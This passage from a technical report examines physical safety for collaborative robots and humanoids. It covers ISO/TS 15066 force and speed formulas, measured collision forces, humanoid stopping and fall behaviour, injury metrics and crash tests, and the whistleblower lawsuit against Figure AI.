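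The stiffness values are a bigger problem. At 80 N, the abdomen absorbs roughly six times as much energy as the specified spring, so the formula is very cautious there. The error for the shin is more worrying because the formula allows a robot to move nearly 50 per cent too fast. At ISO's impact limit of 260 N, the specified spring stores 0.56 joules, but the measured tissue stores only 0.26. The formula also allows too high a speed for the pelvic bone.

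These measurements have their own uncertainties. Tissue stiffness depends on how quickly the tissue deforms, and the researchers used only impacts, which gave higher values than slow pressing. They also had to scale up results from a small probe to represent blunt contact. Some body parts also shifted in their straps, though usually only after the linear part of the curve.

Behrens and Zimmermann propose a new way to assign five common springs to the body parts, with 150 N/mm for the shin and pelvic bone and 10 N/mm for the abdomen. Even then, the instrument could not reproduce the soft start. That would require a softer top layer, which would make the pressure film wrinkle and give false readings.

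### Motors that keep pushing

The derivation also assumes that no outside force acts during the collision. But a robot's motors may keep driving the arm forward until the controller detects the contact and reacts.

Svarny and colleagues measured 2,250 collisions with two cobots and one conventional industrial robot. They estimated each robot's mass from the impulse it delivered before the force peaked. At low speeds, the estimate for the UR10e was as high as 60 kg, about five times the effective mass they had calculated for its posture. They suggest that the controller's behaviour partly explains the difference.

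The type of stop also made a large difference. When a pressure-sensitive skin triggered the UR10e's emergency stop, the peak force in clamped contacts was on average 56 per cent lower than without the skin. With the same skin and a gentler stop, it was only 10 per cent lower. In free impacts, the padding alone reduced the force by about 40 per cent, and the skin's sensors did not reduce it further.

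Svarny and colleagues extended ISO's formula to include the energy that padding absorbs. With padding that compresses by 16 mm, the permitted speed for a UR10e clamping a hand rises from 0.26 to 0.35 m/s. The new formula predicted contact forces for padded robots better than ISO's. In some set-ups, the robot could move up to four times as fast as ISO's formula allows and stay within the force limits.

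Kirschner and colleagues found that the formula can underestimate collision forces, which makes the error dangerous. They drove four cobots into a fixed instrument fitted with a spring that represented a hand. For the Techman TM5 at 0.28 m/s, the formula predicted about 260 N, even assuming an infinite hand mass. The instrument measured 427 N close to the robot and 292 N when the contact point was 20 cm further out. The low prediction is surprising because the researchers used the robot's total mass instead of only the mass of its moving parts, which should have made the prediction too high.

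The more exact effective mass for the Franka arm was 2.9 kg, compared with 5.54 kg from the shortcut, so it allowed a higher speed of 0.55 m/s. At that speed, the measured forces were 413 N and 347 N, still well above the limit of 280 N. In this test, the shortcut's excess mass had partly made up for effects that the model leaves out. A more accurate value for one part of a simple model can therefore make the result less safe.

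Kirschner and colleagues also tested impacts with a person's back, but the hand results are better evidence because the paper's speeds for the back do not follow from the masses, stiffness and force limit it lists.

### A trapped hand and four speed limits

Clamping matters most for light body parts. A free hand has an effective mass of only 0.6 kg, so it moves away easily and the force stays low. If the hand is against a table, nearly all the robot's energy goes into the tissue. ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limit for clamped contact but keeps the same mass in the formula, which Zanella and colleagues object to. The table shows the permitted speeds for a 15 kg robot and a hand with a stiffness of 75 N/mm.

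| Force limit | Hand counts as 0.6 kg | Hand cannot move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 280 N (impact) | 1.35 m/s | 0.26 m/s |
| 140 N (slow pressing) | 0.67 m/s | 0.13 m/s |

Competent engineers could defend more than one of these speeds because, as Kirschner and colleagues show, ISO/TS 15066 defines its two kinds of contact inconsistently. In one place it distinguishes them by whether the body part can move away, and in another it also considers how long the contact lasts. Many cobots back off as soon as they detect a collision, so they may trap a hand against a table for only a fraction of a second. That contact is quasi-static by the first definition but too short to be quasi-static by the second.

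Experts treat clamping impacts differently. Svarny and colleagues assume the hand can't move, and apply a limit of 280 N for the first half-second and 140 N after that. DGUV's guide also allows a short peak up to the impact limit during clamping. Zanella and colleagues recommend the stricter combination of treating the body part as immovable and applying the slow-pressing limit. Behrens and Elkmann read the specification as forbidding fast clamping impacts.

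The top left speed in the table is the hardest to defend because it is calculated as if a trapped hand were free. Kirschner and colleagues calculated similar speeds for their four robots the same way, from 1.25 to 1.29 m/s. They expected the forces to exceed the instrument's 500 N maximum and did not run the tests.

ISO's 2020 draft of the new ISO 10218-2 moved the two definitions to footnotes and added information on measuring forces, but Kirschner and colleagues thought this was not enough. They suggest separate terms for whether the body part can move and for the phase of contact. Engineers at ABB have tried to fix the calculation instead. *An extended two-mass model for clamping hazards in human-robot-collaboration* (Byner, Clever and colleagues, 2022) extends ISO's model to estimate the forces and permissible speeds when a robot clamps someone against a surrounding structure.

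Assuming the worst case everywhere is safer but makes the robot very slow. If a robot can't tell which body part it might hit or whether it might clamp that part, it has to keep to the speed limit for a clamped face, which Zanella and colleagues calculate is about 6 per cent of the limit for a free impact on the back.

### Measuring instead of calculating

Kirschner et al. and Svarny et al. both conclude that integrators should measure forces on the real installation. The formula is still useful for choosing a first speed to test and seeing whether a lighter tool or more padding would help. But the tests on hands show that it can be wrong by more than 100 N, so it shouldn't be the only evidence that a robot is safe.

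Kirschner and colleagues needed about 0.87 hours to find a safe speed by measurement for one contact point and one body part, without measuring pressure. Testing three contact points with two body parts would take more than five hours. The integrator may have to repeat the measurements after even a small change to the installation. The researchers consider this uneconomical for robots that often switch tasks.

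A collision-force map shows the force a particular robot produces at different speeds and positions, and is meant to let an integrator confirm a speed with only a few tests. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) built such a map for two cobots and found that the force also depends on the height of the contact point. This kind of map is practical for an arm with a fixed base because testers can repeat a measurement at the same position in the workspace with the same postures and controller.

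## Stopping a robot that must keep its balance

When the power to a bolted-down arm goes off, its brakes clamp the joints and the arm normally stays where it is. Without power, a humanoid standing on two feet topples or its legs give way, because its motors have to keep correcting its balance. ISO is drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that rely on active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It was still a committee draft in June 2026.

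Machine-safety standards assume that a machine becomes safe by losing power and then stays safe without energy or computation. A humanoid's safe state is a balanced stand, which its controller must actively maintain, so the robot loses that state if the battery runs out or the software crashes. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference the fail-passive gap.

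Setting numeric limits by this method requires testing the machine's worst-case stop. A humanoid can take too long to stop, or it can fall, and trying to prevent one can cause the other.

### Support and the capture point

A motionless robot can stay upright if its centre of mass is above its support area. With both feet on the ground, this area covers the two footprints and the space between them. In the middle of a step, it is a single footprint.

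A moving robot needs more than that, because its momentum can carry it past the edge of its foot. Engineers usually analyse this with a simple model, the linear inverted pendulum, in which the robot is a single mass at a constant height h and the ground pushes on it from one point under the feet. If that point is a distance d ahead of the mass, the mass slows down at a rate of:

a = g × d / h

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The deceleration shrinks as the mass gets closer to the point. The mass comes to rest exactly above the point if ½v² = ½(g/h)d², where v is its speed at the start, so:

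d = v × √(h/g)

The capture point is the place this distance ahead of the mass. *Quadruped Capturability and Push Recovery via a Switched-Systems Characterization of Dynamic Balance* (2022) explains that a robot can stop without taking a step if its support area covers a capture point. Otherwise it has to step.

Suppose a robot's centre of mass is 0.7 m high and its toes are 10 cm ahead of that centre. At 1 m/s the capture point is 27 cm ahead, beyond the toes. Without stepping, the robot can stop only from about 0.37 m/s or less, and it can't slow down faster than 1.4 m/s². The arm in the earlier worked example braked from 1 m/s in 0.3 seconds, or 3.3 m/s², and a humanoid that tried to match that without stepping would tip over its toes.

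An abrupt stop can cause a fall. Ding and colleagues point out that a robot generally cannot freeze in the middle of a step and has to put its foot down near the capture point first. The stopping time therefore depends on when in the step the stop signal arrives, and the separation distance has to be based on the longest stopping time.

A robot may need more than one step to stop. It is N-step capturable if it can come to rest within N steps, although definitions vary slightly. In *Capturability-based Analysis of Legged Robot with Consideration of Swing Legs* (2016), each well-placed step reduces the number still needed by one. A planner can use this count to limit the stopping distance. The planner in *Capturability-Aware Footstep Planning in Cluttered Environments* (2026) lets a robot enter the next part of a corridor only if it could stop there. It calculates the farthest stopping point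 by starting at the current foothold and adding the maximum step length for each remaining step. With two steps left of at most 0.3 m each, the last foothold is no more than 0.6 m from the current one.

That comes close to the known stopping distance a separation formula needs, but it holds only if the real robot can take the planned steps. A shove, a slippery floor or a heavy box changes the calculation. Capture points are also very hard to compute for realistic models of legged robots.

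### The Siemens test cell

Ding and colleagues at Siemens tried to find out how far engineers can assess a humanoid's stop using existing standards. They put a Unitree G1, a small humanoid, in a 3 × 1.5 m cell, where it carried a one-inch cube between two workstations. A conveyor closed off most of the cell, and a light curtain guarded the open side.

The safety function has three stages. Detection occurs when someone interrupts the light curtain or presses the emergency stop. In evaluation, a safety controller outside the robot determines that the robot must stop. In reaction, a program on the robot's own computer receives a wireless message and commands the walking controller to bring the robot to a balanced stand.

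The engineers compared this chain with a published Siemens design for an emergency stop on an ordinary machine. In that design, the reaction stage is a pair of contactors, electrically operated switches that cut power to the motor.

| Stage | Reference design | Dangerous failures per hour | G1 cell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Emergency-stop button | 0.91 × 10⁻⁹ | Light curtain and emergency-stop button |
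| Evaluation | Safety controller | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | Safety controller |
| Reaction | Two contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | Wireless link, robot's computer and walking controller |
| Total | | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | Unknown |

The reference total equals one dangerous failure in about 15,500 years of continuous operation, well within performance level e. The first two stages of the G1 cell could probably reach the same level, although the engineers haven't yet calculated the rates for the parts they installed. Nobody has established a failure rate for the last stage. The robot's computer is ordinary hardware without a safety rating, and the walking controller is proprietary. The stop fails if any stage fails, so a very reliable light curtain can't make up for the last stage's unknown failure rate.

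Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the G1's stop to category 1. It looks more like category 2, because the motors must stay powered after the robot stops.

### How long the G1 takes to stop

The engineers also listed the delays between someone crossing the light curtain and the robot standing still.

| Part of the response | Time (ms) | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light curtain reacts | 11 | Data sheet |
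| Safety controller reads the signal | 4–10 | Configured |
| Safety controller runs its program | 15–40 | Measured |
| Wireless message arrives | 30–39, or up to 192 before the timeout | Measured delay; configured timeout |
| Robot's computer receives the command | 5–20 | Measured |
| Robot comes to a stand | 300–1,000 | Measured on video |

With the measured wireless delay, the largest values add up to 1.12 seconds, which matches the worst case of about 1.1 seconds that Ding and colleagues give. With the timeout instead, they add up to 1.27 seconds. The longer time is better for calculating a separation distance, because a message can arrive just before the timeout without making the robot halt any earlier.

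At 1.6 m/s, a person covers 1.8 m in 1.12 seconds and 2.0 m in 1.27 seconds. If the robot is also walking toward the light curtain at 0.5 m/s, keeps that speed until the stop command takes effect and then slows evenly over one second, it adds about 0.4 m. The total is then 2.4 m before any allowance for the light curtain, so the safeguard around a 1.5 m wide cell would need more room than the cell itself.

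The G1's stopping time isn't unusually long, since the shoulder of KUKA's KR 6 R900 arm can take 0.68 seconds to stop. But engineers know the upper limit better for the arm, because KUKA publishes its stopping times for known conditions. Ding and colleagues give a single range for the G1, without separating it by walking speed or by when in the step the command arrived.

### Twelve lost connections

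A robot that depends on a wireless stop command must also be safe when the connection fails. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* says that an early version of the company's Digit humanoid had an external safety controller and fell over when it had communication problems. Agility later put a safety controller on board and added a controlled (category 1) stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that this controller's safety functions meet performance level d. Agility still kept its deployed robots behind barriers because it did not consider these measures enough to guarantee people's safety.

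In the Siemens cell, the G1 halts by itself if it stops receiving valid safety messages. Ding and colleagues tested this by switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging the wired network and stopping the safety controller, three times each. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a balanced stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

The trials show that a humanoid can lose its connection without falling. But the slowest of the 12 took slightly longer than the worst case of 1.27 seconds calculated above, even though a lost connection skips the first three delays in the table. The excess is small and could be partly rounding, but it means the calculated worst case has no margin.

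Twelve trials are also too few to rule out rare falls. A robot that falls in one stop out of five would still have about a 7 per cent chance of getting through 12 stops without falling. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a robot falls less than once in 1,000 stops, testers would need about 3,000 stops in a row without a fall, under conditions that match its real work. Even one fall in 1,000 stops might be too many. At that rate, a robot that stops once an hour would fall 10⁻³ times per hour, a thousand times the rate of dangerous failures that performance level d allows. The gap is very large, although the comparison is rough because performance levels mainly concern faults in the control system.

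The test plan also included people entering the cell and emergency stops while the robot walked, picked up the cube or put it down, with 20 to 30 trials of each. Ding and colleagues do not report separate results for these. They left several measurements to a follow-up study:

- the stopping distance at different speeds
- how often the robot stops for no good reason
- how many lost wireless messages the system tolerates

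None of the 12 trials disabled the walking controller, which must keep the robot upright. The controller's failure rate and its behaviour under faults are still unknown.

### Predicting whether a stop will work

A robot could try to avoid moments when a stop is likely to fail. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to estimate the chance that a stop would succeed if it began immediately. When the estimate gets too low, the monitor starts the stop before the robot reaches a state from which it can't stop safely. Three of the Siemens engineers took part in this work, which also used a G1 carrying an object from a conveyor.

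The researchers could not safely collect thousands of failed stops on a real robot, so they used a simulator:

1. They recorded 40 runs of the task on the real robot.
2. They loaded states from these runs into the simulator and triggered a stop from each one.
3. They labelled a state safe if the robot reached a set standing posture without falling or hitting anything.
4. They trained the network on the labels, then took more samples from the parts of the task where it made the most mistakes.

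In simulation, the targeted sampling achieved a similar detection rate with fewer samples. The network recognised 87.9 per cent of unsafe states after training on 7,339 samples, whereas with evenly spaced sampling it needed 12,564 to reach 89.2 per cent.

The next table shows how often the monitor was right under different conditions. The results for the three threshold settings come from one simulation experiment, and the two friction results come from another.

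| Test | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation, strictest threshold | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| Simulation, middle threshold | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| Simulation, loosest threshold | 81.5% | 98.9% |
| Simulation, normal friction | 88.8% | 91.9% |
| Simulation, high friction | 74.7% | 91.5% |
| Real robot, five new runs | 94.1% | 70.0% |

In five runs on the real robot, the monitor missed about one in 17 unsafe states and gave false alarms for three in ten safe states. A missed state is harmless unless the robot has to stop at that moment, but the false alarms would keep interrupting its work. States from the same run resemble each other, so these results provide less evidence than the same number of independent states would.

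Sun and colleagues explain that a stop typically failed because the robot's upper body hit something while its legs stood still, not because the robot fell. The stop raises the arms to a set position regardless of the surroundings, so it is risky while the robot is reaching over a conveyor. The monitor rated steady walking as safe. The accuracy figures are therefore mainly evidence that the monitor can predict arm collisions in one known workspace.

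In the friction test, the simulated floor had more grip, so the robot's feet no longer slipped slightly as it braked, and it tripped instead. The share of unsafe states rose from 30.5 to 36.8 per cent, and the monitor detected far fewer of them. A new floor coating in a warehouse could have the same effect.

Sun and colleagues argue that recognising more than 99 per cent of unsafe states meets the requirements of safety integrity level (SIL) 2, which roughly corresponds to performance level d. This claim is too strong, because SIL 2 allows a failure probability of up to 1 per cent per demand only for functions that have to act at most once a year. A monitor that checks a walking robot all day has to meet a limit on failures per hour, and the network's accuracy on simulated states does not measure that rate. At that detection rate, the network also flagged 38 per cent of safe states as unsafe.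 Ding and colleagues are more cautious about the same monitor, and say that it gives a probability rather than a certifiable guarantee.

The monitor could still be a good second layer of protection. It would reduce the number of moments when a stop is likely to fail, and engineers could use it to find which parts of a task need a different stopping movement.

### Crouching, sitting and wheels

A robot could also lower itself when someone comes near. Agility's latest humanoid, Digit 5, ducks near people, according to *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026). In the pendulum model, lowering the centre of mass from 0.7 to 0.4 m moves the capture point at 1 m/s from 27 to 20 cm ahead and allows harder braking. It also reduces the height from which the robot could fall.

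A crouching robot still balances on its feet, and its bent knees carry its weight. If the power fails, it drops unless brakes or mechanical stops hold the joints. Sitting or kneeling is a bigger improvement than crouching if the robot's structure carries its weight, because the controller can then cut the power without causing a fall. That would restore the kind of safe state that existing standards assume.

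If the robot needs two seconds to sit down after it has stopped walking, a person can walk another 3.2 m before it is seated. Whether the response time should include those two seconds depends on the risk assessment. They count if a fall from standing is judged a serious hazard, but not if a balanced stand is judged safe enough for a person to approach. Folding legs could also trap someone who is already close, so sitting down may be the right response when a person is three metres away but not when they are half a metre away.

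A wheeled robot avoids this problem only if its base can stand without active control. ISO's draft covers self-balancing wheeled robots as well as legged ones, because a robot on two parallel wheels also falls over without power. A base with four wheels spread well apart can use ordinary brakes and stay upright with the power off. It can still tip if it brakes too hard, but with the front wheels 30 cm ahead of a centre of mass 0.7 m high, it can brake at up to 4.2 m/s², three times the limit for the two-legged robot above. A heavy box in outstretched arms would lower that limit.

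Standard tests for stopping are also easier to find for wheeled robots. A test standard for wheeled service robots from ISO (2016) includes stopping distance, and a report on test methods from ISO (2020) has a procedure for measuring how far a mobile robot travels during a protective stop. The equivalent standard for the movement of legged robots, from ISO (2026), is explicitly not intended for verifying safety requirements. For a warehouse with flat floors, a stable wheeled base therefore seems the best of these remedies, but it can't handle stairs and high thresholds, which are among the main reasons for building a robot with legs.

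### Falling under control

When a robot cannot avoid falling, it can still try to limit the damage to itself. *SafeFall* (2025) combines a network that predicts unavoidable falls with a learned policy that takes over only when the network predicts one. The policy spreads the impact over a longer time and a larger area and keeps fragile parts away from the ground. Tests on a full-scale humanoid included tripping it with a rope as it ran at 3 m/s.

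*Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) trains one policy to prevent falls, soften impacts and get up again, with the aim of protecting the robot's hardware. The paper also describes earlier methods that steer a falling robot so that safer parts of its body hit the ground. But a movement that saves an expensive sensor might swing an arm or turn the body toward someone nearby. Protecting bystanders would require a policy that also tracks where people are and penalizes hitting them much more than damaging the robot.

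The way people fall is only a partial model for how a humanoid should fall. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that soft tissue covers most of the human body, while humanoids consist mainly of rigid metal that absorbs little impact.

A controlled fall also needs working motors and a working computer, so it can't help after a complete loss of power, but padding can. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) reports a test in which researchers fitted a humanoid with soft protective materials and cut its power while it was dancing. In other trials, a learned policy turned the falling robot so that its padded parts landed first, and the robot suffered no structural damage. The padding might also soften a blow to a person, but the lack of damage to the robot isn't evidence that it would.

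None of these methods prevents the robot from falling on someone, so a separation distance that accounts for falls has to include the robot's height. For a humanoid 1.3 m tall, roughly the height of the G1, this could increase the 2.4 m calculated above by as much as 1.3 m.

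## Contact and falls: how hard a humanoid can hit a person

ISO allows an impact of 280 newtons on the breastbone. The two-mass model in ISO/TS 15066 gives about twice that force for a 35 kg humanoid that walks into someone's chest at 1 m/s. If the robot topples onto the person, the force could be nearly five times the limit. These estimates come from simple mechanics, but they exceed the limit by so much that more accurate ones probably would too.

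### Effective mass on two feet

A humanoid can hit someone with its hands, elbows, shoulders, head, knees or feet, and each has a different effective mass. That mass also depends on how the robot is standing.

As a rough model, treat the robot as a stiff, uniform pole of mass m = 35 kg and height L = 1.5 m. If its feet grip the floor, the pole can only pivot about them. Its effective mass for a horizontal contact at height z is then:

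m_R = mL² / 3z²

At 1.2 m, about chest height on an adult, this comes to 18 kg. At 0.75 m it is 47 kg, which is more than the robot's total mass because the floor holds the feet in place. If the feet slip, the figures fall to 17 kg at 1.2 m and 35 kg at 0.75 m.

ISO's simplified formula for an arm's effective mass, half the moving mass plus the payload, gives 17.5 kg at every contact height. That is close enough at 1.2 m, but for a seated person whose chest is at 0.75 m, the resulting speed limit is about a third too high.

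A real humanoid's joints move during a collision, so many contacts will be lighter than this. The table uses an assumed mass of 3 kg for a hand on a bent arm and ISO's values for the chest.

| Part that hits the chest | Effective mass (kg) | Speed (m/s) | Peak force (N) | Speed allowed by the 280 N limit (m/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand, reaching forward as the robot walks | 3 | 2.0 | 530 | 1.06 |
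| Upper body, at 1.2 m | 18 | 1.0 | 560 | 0.50 |
| Hips, at 0.75 m | 47 | 1.0 | 730 | 0.38 |

The hand is light, but it moves fast because its reaching speed adds to the robot's walking speed. If the person is also walking toward the robot at 1.6 m/s, the hand's force rises to about 950 N.

Zanella and colleagues warn that energy the tissue does not absorb can cause further motion after the impact. A humanoid could push the person over, or lose its balance and fall on them. ISO's speed formula covers only the initial impact.

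### Joints that trap fingers

*Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) cites a report from an American car workers' union in which most robot injuries involved a clamped body part. A humanoid has gaps that open and close at its knees, hips, elbows and fingers.

A joint that exerts a torque τ squeezes a finger at distance r from its axis with a force of τ/r. A knee that can exert 100 newton-metres could therefore squeeze a finger 5 cm from the axis with 2,000 N, while ISO allows 140 N for slow pressing on a forefinger. To stay within that limit, the knee could exert at most 7 newton-metres, which is probably too little to hold up a crouching robot.

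Designers can often limit the force on a trapped finger by making a robot's arm push less hard, but doing the same with its legs may make it fall. They therefore have to cover the leg joints to keep fingers out, or leave gaps too wide to trap them.

Light robots can also clamp people hard. Haddadin and colleagues found that an arm with little inertia can exert very large forces when it is nearly straight, and a nearly straight leg has the same leverage.

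### The energy of a fall

If the centre of mass of a 35 kg robot drops 0.6 m, the fall releases:

E = mgh = 35 × 9.81 × 0.6 = 206 J

In the earlier chest example, the tissue could absorb 1.57 J before the force reached ISO's limit. The fall releases about 130 times as much energy.

The energy ratio overstates the load on any one spot. The force on a spring grows with the square root of the energy it absorbs, so 130 times the energy means about 11 times the force, even if one spot on the chest absorbs all of it. The floor and other parts of both bodies usually absorb some of the energy. A falling robot also hits a standing person early in the fall, before it reaches full speed.

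The pole model gives a rough figure for that last case. If the top of the robot strikes a standing adult's chest at a height of 1.2 m, the robot's centre of mass has dropped only 15 cm, releasing 52 J. The top is moving toward the chest at about 2.4 m/s with an effective mass of 18 kg. The two-mass model then gives a peak force of about 1,330 N. This force is only a rough estimate, because the model also predicts that the chest compresses by 53 mm, well beyond the range tested in the pain experiments.

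Someone on the floor is in more danger, because the top of the falling robot is moving at nearly 6 m/s by the time its centre of mass has dropped 0.6 m. The floor also stops the person's body from moving back when it is hit.

A robot that falls on someone also keeps pressing on them after the impact. A 35 kg robot weighs 343 N, and ISO's limit for slow pressing on the abdomen is 110 N. The robot would exceed that limit with a third of its weight resting on someone's stomach, and without power it could not get off.

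### Measures of injury

At these forces the concern is broken bones and head injuries, so pain thresholds are no longer enough. Car safety engineers grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 0 (no injury) to 6 (fatal). Level 3 is a serious injury.

To estimate the risk to the head, they often use the head injury criterion (HIC), which they calculate from the acceleration of a dummy's head:

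HIC = the largest value of (t₂ − t₁) × a^2.5

Here a is the average acceleration between times t₁ and t₂, in multiples of g. The HIC15 version uses intervals of up to 15 milliseconds. An average of about 64 g for 15 milliseconds gives an HIC15 of 500. Because of the exponent, doubling the acceleration makes the HIC 5.7 times as high.

Haddadin and colleagues point out that some early robotics papers calculated the HIC with acceleration in metres per second squared instead of g. This mistake makes the HIC about 300 times too high, so slow robots looked deadly.

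Other measures deal with fractures. *Intelligent Collision Management in Dynamic Environments for Human-Centered Robots* (2017) describes an experimental study that found the HIC poorly suited to robots and proposed contact force as an indicator of likely fracture instead. Researchers have also measured the energy needed to break pieces of skull by adding up the work done on the bone until it broke. Zanella and colleagues report that this energy varied less between tests than peak force did.

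Energy thresholds describe structural failure, so they are of little use for predicting bruises or mild concussion. They also depend on whose bones were tested. According to *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), most published impact experiments used the bodies of older adults. Older bones tend to break more easily, so the results may be conservative for a 30-year-old warehouse worker, but they are a poor guide for a child.

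### Crash tests with robots

Haddadin and colleagues drove a 14 kg robot arm, with an effective mass of about 4 kg, into a standard adult dummy at 0.2 to 2 m/s at the crash-test centre of Germany's automobile club. Every injury measure for the head, neck and chest fell in the lowest quarter of the safest category used for cars. After further tests with heavier industrial robots, they concluded that, by the usual head-injury measures, a robot of any mass moving at up to about 2 m/s does not threaten an unclamped head.

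This is good evidence that a free blow from a slow arm is unlikely to kill anyone. It is weaker evidence about lesser injuries, because car engineers designed the HIC to separate life-threatening crashes from the rest, and their tests usually start at about 10 m/s. The researchers said that robotics needed measures for minor injuries. They also identified clamping as a major source of serious injury, especially with heavy robots.

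The result is different for children and in faster collisions. In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) drove a wheeled robot into an adult dummy and a 15 kg child dummy. The robot weighed 60 kg alone and 133 kg with a dummy passenger.

| Speed (m/s) | HIC15, child's head | Chance of a broken shin, adult |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 10 | 7.7% |
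| 1.5 | 44 | 14.9% |
| 3.1 | 549 | 33.2% |

The car industry accepts an HIC15 of up to 500, which corresponds to a 5 per cent chance of serious head injury. The researchers estimated a 14 per cent chance at 549. The child's chest was more likely to be seriously injured at 3.1 m/s, with a 32 per cent chance from the 60 kg robot and 51 per cent from the 133 kg one.

The two robots hit the chest with almost the same peak force, 1.26 and 1.27 kN, much as the two-mass model predicts for robots far heavier than the body they hit. In Paez-Granados and Billard's simulations, adding robot mass above 20 kg made little difference to head injuries, and the risk dropped substantially only below 10 kg. Most humanoids weigh well over 20 kg, so making one somewhat lighter would do little to protect a child it walks into.

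In their simulations, children aged 3 to 12 have a 5 per cent risk of a fractured skull at a relative speed of 1.41 m/s. A humanoid and a child walking toward each other could easily exceed that speed. The simulations also predict concussion in small children at 0.15 m/s. But the crash test at 1.0 m/s gave an HIC15 of only 10, so either the simulation is too pessimistic or the HIC is a poor guide to concussion.

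The fall was often worse than the first impact. In 7 of 14 trials with the child dummy, the head hit the ground hard enough to make serious injury more likely than not. The same happened in one of the three trials in which the adult dummy fell. The risk was present at every collision speed tested. A dummy can't step to regain its balance, so the tests overstate how often a healthy adult would fall, but they may not overstate it by much for a toddler or a frail older person.

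Hands need separate tests because sharp edges can injure them at low force. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024) reports 720 collisions with pig feet, which stood in for human hands. The feet were free to recoil, and the impactors had edges or points, with effective masses of 3 to 9 kg and speeds of 0.25 to 2 m/s. The injuries differed significantly from those in earlier tests on clamped specimens, and the parts representing fingers and the back of the hand were the most vulnerable. A humanoid could hit a person's hand in this way with its own hand or with a kitchen knife it was holding.

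### What humanoid tests have measured

*Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* reports some of the few direct measurements of a humanoid's blows and falls. The researchers pushed over a 42 kg EngineAI PM01 onto pressure-sensitive film, with and without padding made of a material that stiffens on impact. They also had the robot's arm strike a punching bag at a fixed speed.

| Test | Peak without covers (N/cm²) | Peak with covers (N/cm²) |
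| --- | --- | --- |
| Torso falls on the floor | 12,280 | 7,160 |
| Arm strikes the bag | 1,940 | 800 |

ISO's impact limit for the breastbone is 240 N/cm². The floor results can't be compared directly with this limit, because a floor is much harder than a chest and produces higher pressures. The bag is a better stand-in for a person, and the arm's peak pressure on it was more than three times the limit even with the covers.

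The covers reduced the area of the bag where pressure exceeded 250 N/cm² from 3.7 cm² to about 1 cm². The film used on the bag only registers pressures above 250 N/cm², so it could not show that a blow met ISO's chest limit. The covers clearly help, but the tests don't show that the robot can hit a person safely with them on.

The same researchers dropped a 5 kg weight from 1 m onto samples of the material. The impact energy was 49 J each time, but the peak force was 86.8 kN without padding and 11.2 kN with 12 mm of padding. The peak force in a fall therefore depends as much on the surfaces as on the energy.

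Controlled falling also reduces the force between the robot and the ground, at least in simulation. Across more than 5,000 simulated falls, *SafeFall* cut the peak contact force by 68.3 per cent compared with continuing to use the walking controller. This figure does not measure the force on a person.

### The Figure AI lawsuit

The most serious public claims about a humanoid's strength come from a lawsuit against the American company Figure AI. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, filed it in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that Figure fired him for raising safety concerns.

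Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the complaint, in which Gruendel alleges that he ran impact tests in July 2025 and that the company's Figure 02 robot moved at "super-human speed" and hit with a force "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". He estimated that this force was more than twice that needed to fracture an adult's skull.

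Gruendel also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched the steel door of a refrigerator beside an employee, leaving a gash a quarter of an inch (6 mm) deep. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025) lists another allegation, that a robot came within two feet of kicking someone in the head. Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* reports Gruendel's claim that the chief engineer disliked how a safety feature looked and had it removed for that reason.

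Figure denies the claims. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company dismissed Gruendel "for poor performance" and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Gruendel says the company cited a change in business direction at the time. While at Figure, he had announced a company centre for humanoid safety. The centre was intended to develop standards for robots working with people, according to heise online's *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots*.

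The meaning of "twenty times" depends on which pain threshold Gruendel used. Twenty times ISO's slow-pressing limit for the face is 1,300 N, while twenty times its impact limit for the breastbone or forefinger is 5,600 N. In the two-mass model, an arm with an effective mass of 3 kg hitting a fixed instrument with a 75 N/mm spring would reach 1,300 N at 2.7 m/s and 5,600 N at almost 12 m/s. A fast humanoid arm could plausibly produce 1,300 N, but 5,600 N would need a much heavier blow or a harder target.

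The court may never decide how hard the robot hits. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that one of the California laws involved protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation. Either Gruendel or Figure could therefore win without a ruling on whether Gruendel's force estimates were right. As of early December 2026, no trial had tested any of the claims, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026).

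### Can a light, soft robot meet the limits by design?

Designers of home humanoids can argue that a robot with light limbs, soft covers and compliant drives will stay within the limits whatever its software does. The two-mass model supports this argument for arms. In the model, a 3 kg arm can hit a chest that is free to move at 1.06 m/s and stay within ISO's limit. It can clamp a hand at 0.30 m/s even under the stricter limit for slow pressing, which is more than twice the speed allowed for the 15 kg cobot in the earlier example.

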